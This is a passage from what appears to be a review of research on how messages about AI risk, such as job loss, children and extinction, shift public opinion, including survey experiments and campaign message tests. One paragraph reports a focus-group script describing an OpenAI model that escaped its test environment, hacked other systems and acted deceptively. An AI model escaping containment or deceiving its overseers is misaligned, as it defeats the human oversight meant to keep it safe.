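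Telling people when AI might take their jobs also barely changed how much they worried about losing work. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group received no date. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called people's beliefs about this "stubborn". The experiment mainly tested the effect of urgency. A description of what happened to people who had already lost work to AI might have had more effect than a forecast that readers could doubt.

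*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI. A similar message about extinction would be harder to write honestly, because experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

Support for regulation may also have less room to grow than other opinions, because majorities of both Democrats and Republicans already favour strict rules. If a message turns mild supporters into strong ones, a question that allows only "support" or "oppose" will not show the change.

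### Tests by campaigners and message-testing companies

Campaigners want to know which messages will make people act, and often test this differently from academic researchers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of advocacy messages by the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The paper's stated aim is to mobilise public support for policies that reduce AI risk.

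In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups of respondents.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes people's opinions or leads them to act. One of the 18 would have come first even if none had changed anyone's mind. In the organisations' own focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

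Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people tend to dismiss extinction warnings because they avoid thoughts of death and find an AI takeover too abstract. This argument is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that five headlines made catastrophe seem more possible. But people can believe a warning and still find a message about their children more compelling.

A later test suggests that a real incident can make catastrophe seem less abstract. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the message-testing company Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August, in which participants recorded their reactions as a script played. The summary doesn't name a sponsor. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did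 not.

In August, the company replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future risks seem plausible.

The two rounds were not a randomised experiment, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the different results. So could the other changes to the August script, which acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The clearest result for policy is that July participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those measures may not need to persuade people that extinction is likely.

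Other communication advice is more cautious about alarming messages. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the communications non-profit FrameWorks Institute, recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics might provoke a backlash. This suggestion is based on an analysis of why people disagreed with a 2023 statement that made the comparison, not on an experiment testing the comparison's effect.

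Campaigners also have high hopes for films. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* as films that mobilised the public. These films are weak evidence for what a documentary about AI would do. Both are about other dangers, and the researchers argue that nuclear war felt real to audiences in 1983 because many remembered the Second World War.

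Some people who favour faster AI development also criticise message tests. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai, which teaches courses on AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. Testing whether a message persuades people does not show that it is true. The same objection applies to a company that tests which promises make people welcome its products.

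### From one message to years of news

Most of these studies measured opinion within minutes of a single message. In Silva Luna and colleagues' first experiment, participants took nine minutes on average to read the article and complete the survey. A small effect measured that soon could disappear by the next day. It could also grow with repetition, as Brauner and colleagues point out, because people see the same themes in the news and on social media for years.

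Outside experiments, people also hear opposing views. In Bingaman and colleagues' study, participants who read both the progress and danger sentences gave an average answer between those of the groups that read only one, but the differences were too small to show that the sentences cancelled each other out. A fuller test would give participants an extinction warning and a rebuttal, each from a source they trust, and question the participants again weeks later.

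Participants' prior knowledge also affects the results. When Hoes and Gilardi began their experiment in February 2024, extinction warnings had been in the news for about a year. Some people in the control group had probably read them, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier coverage had already persuaded most of the people it could persuade, the coverage as a whole could have had a much larger effect than the experiment measured.

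Experiments can also exaggerate the influence of news, because they pay people to read what they might otherwise skip. In the Pew browsing study, few adults opened any in-depth news about AI during a month. Survey experiments are still a small part of the research. Biały and colleagues found them in only 12.4 per cent of the publications they reviewed.
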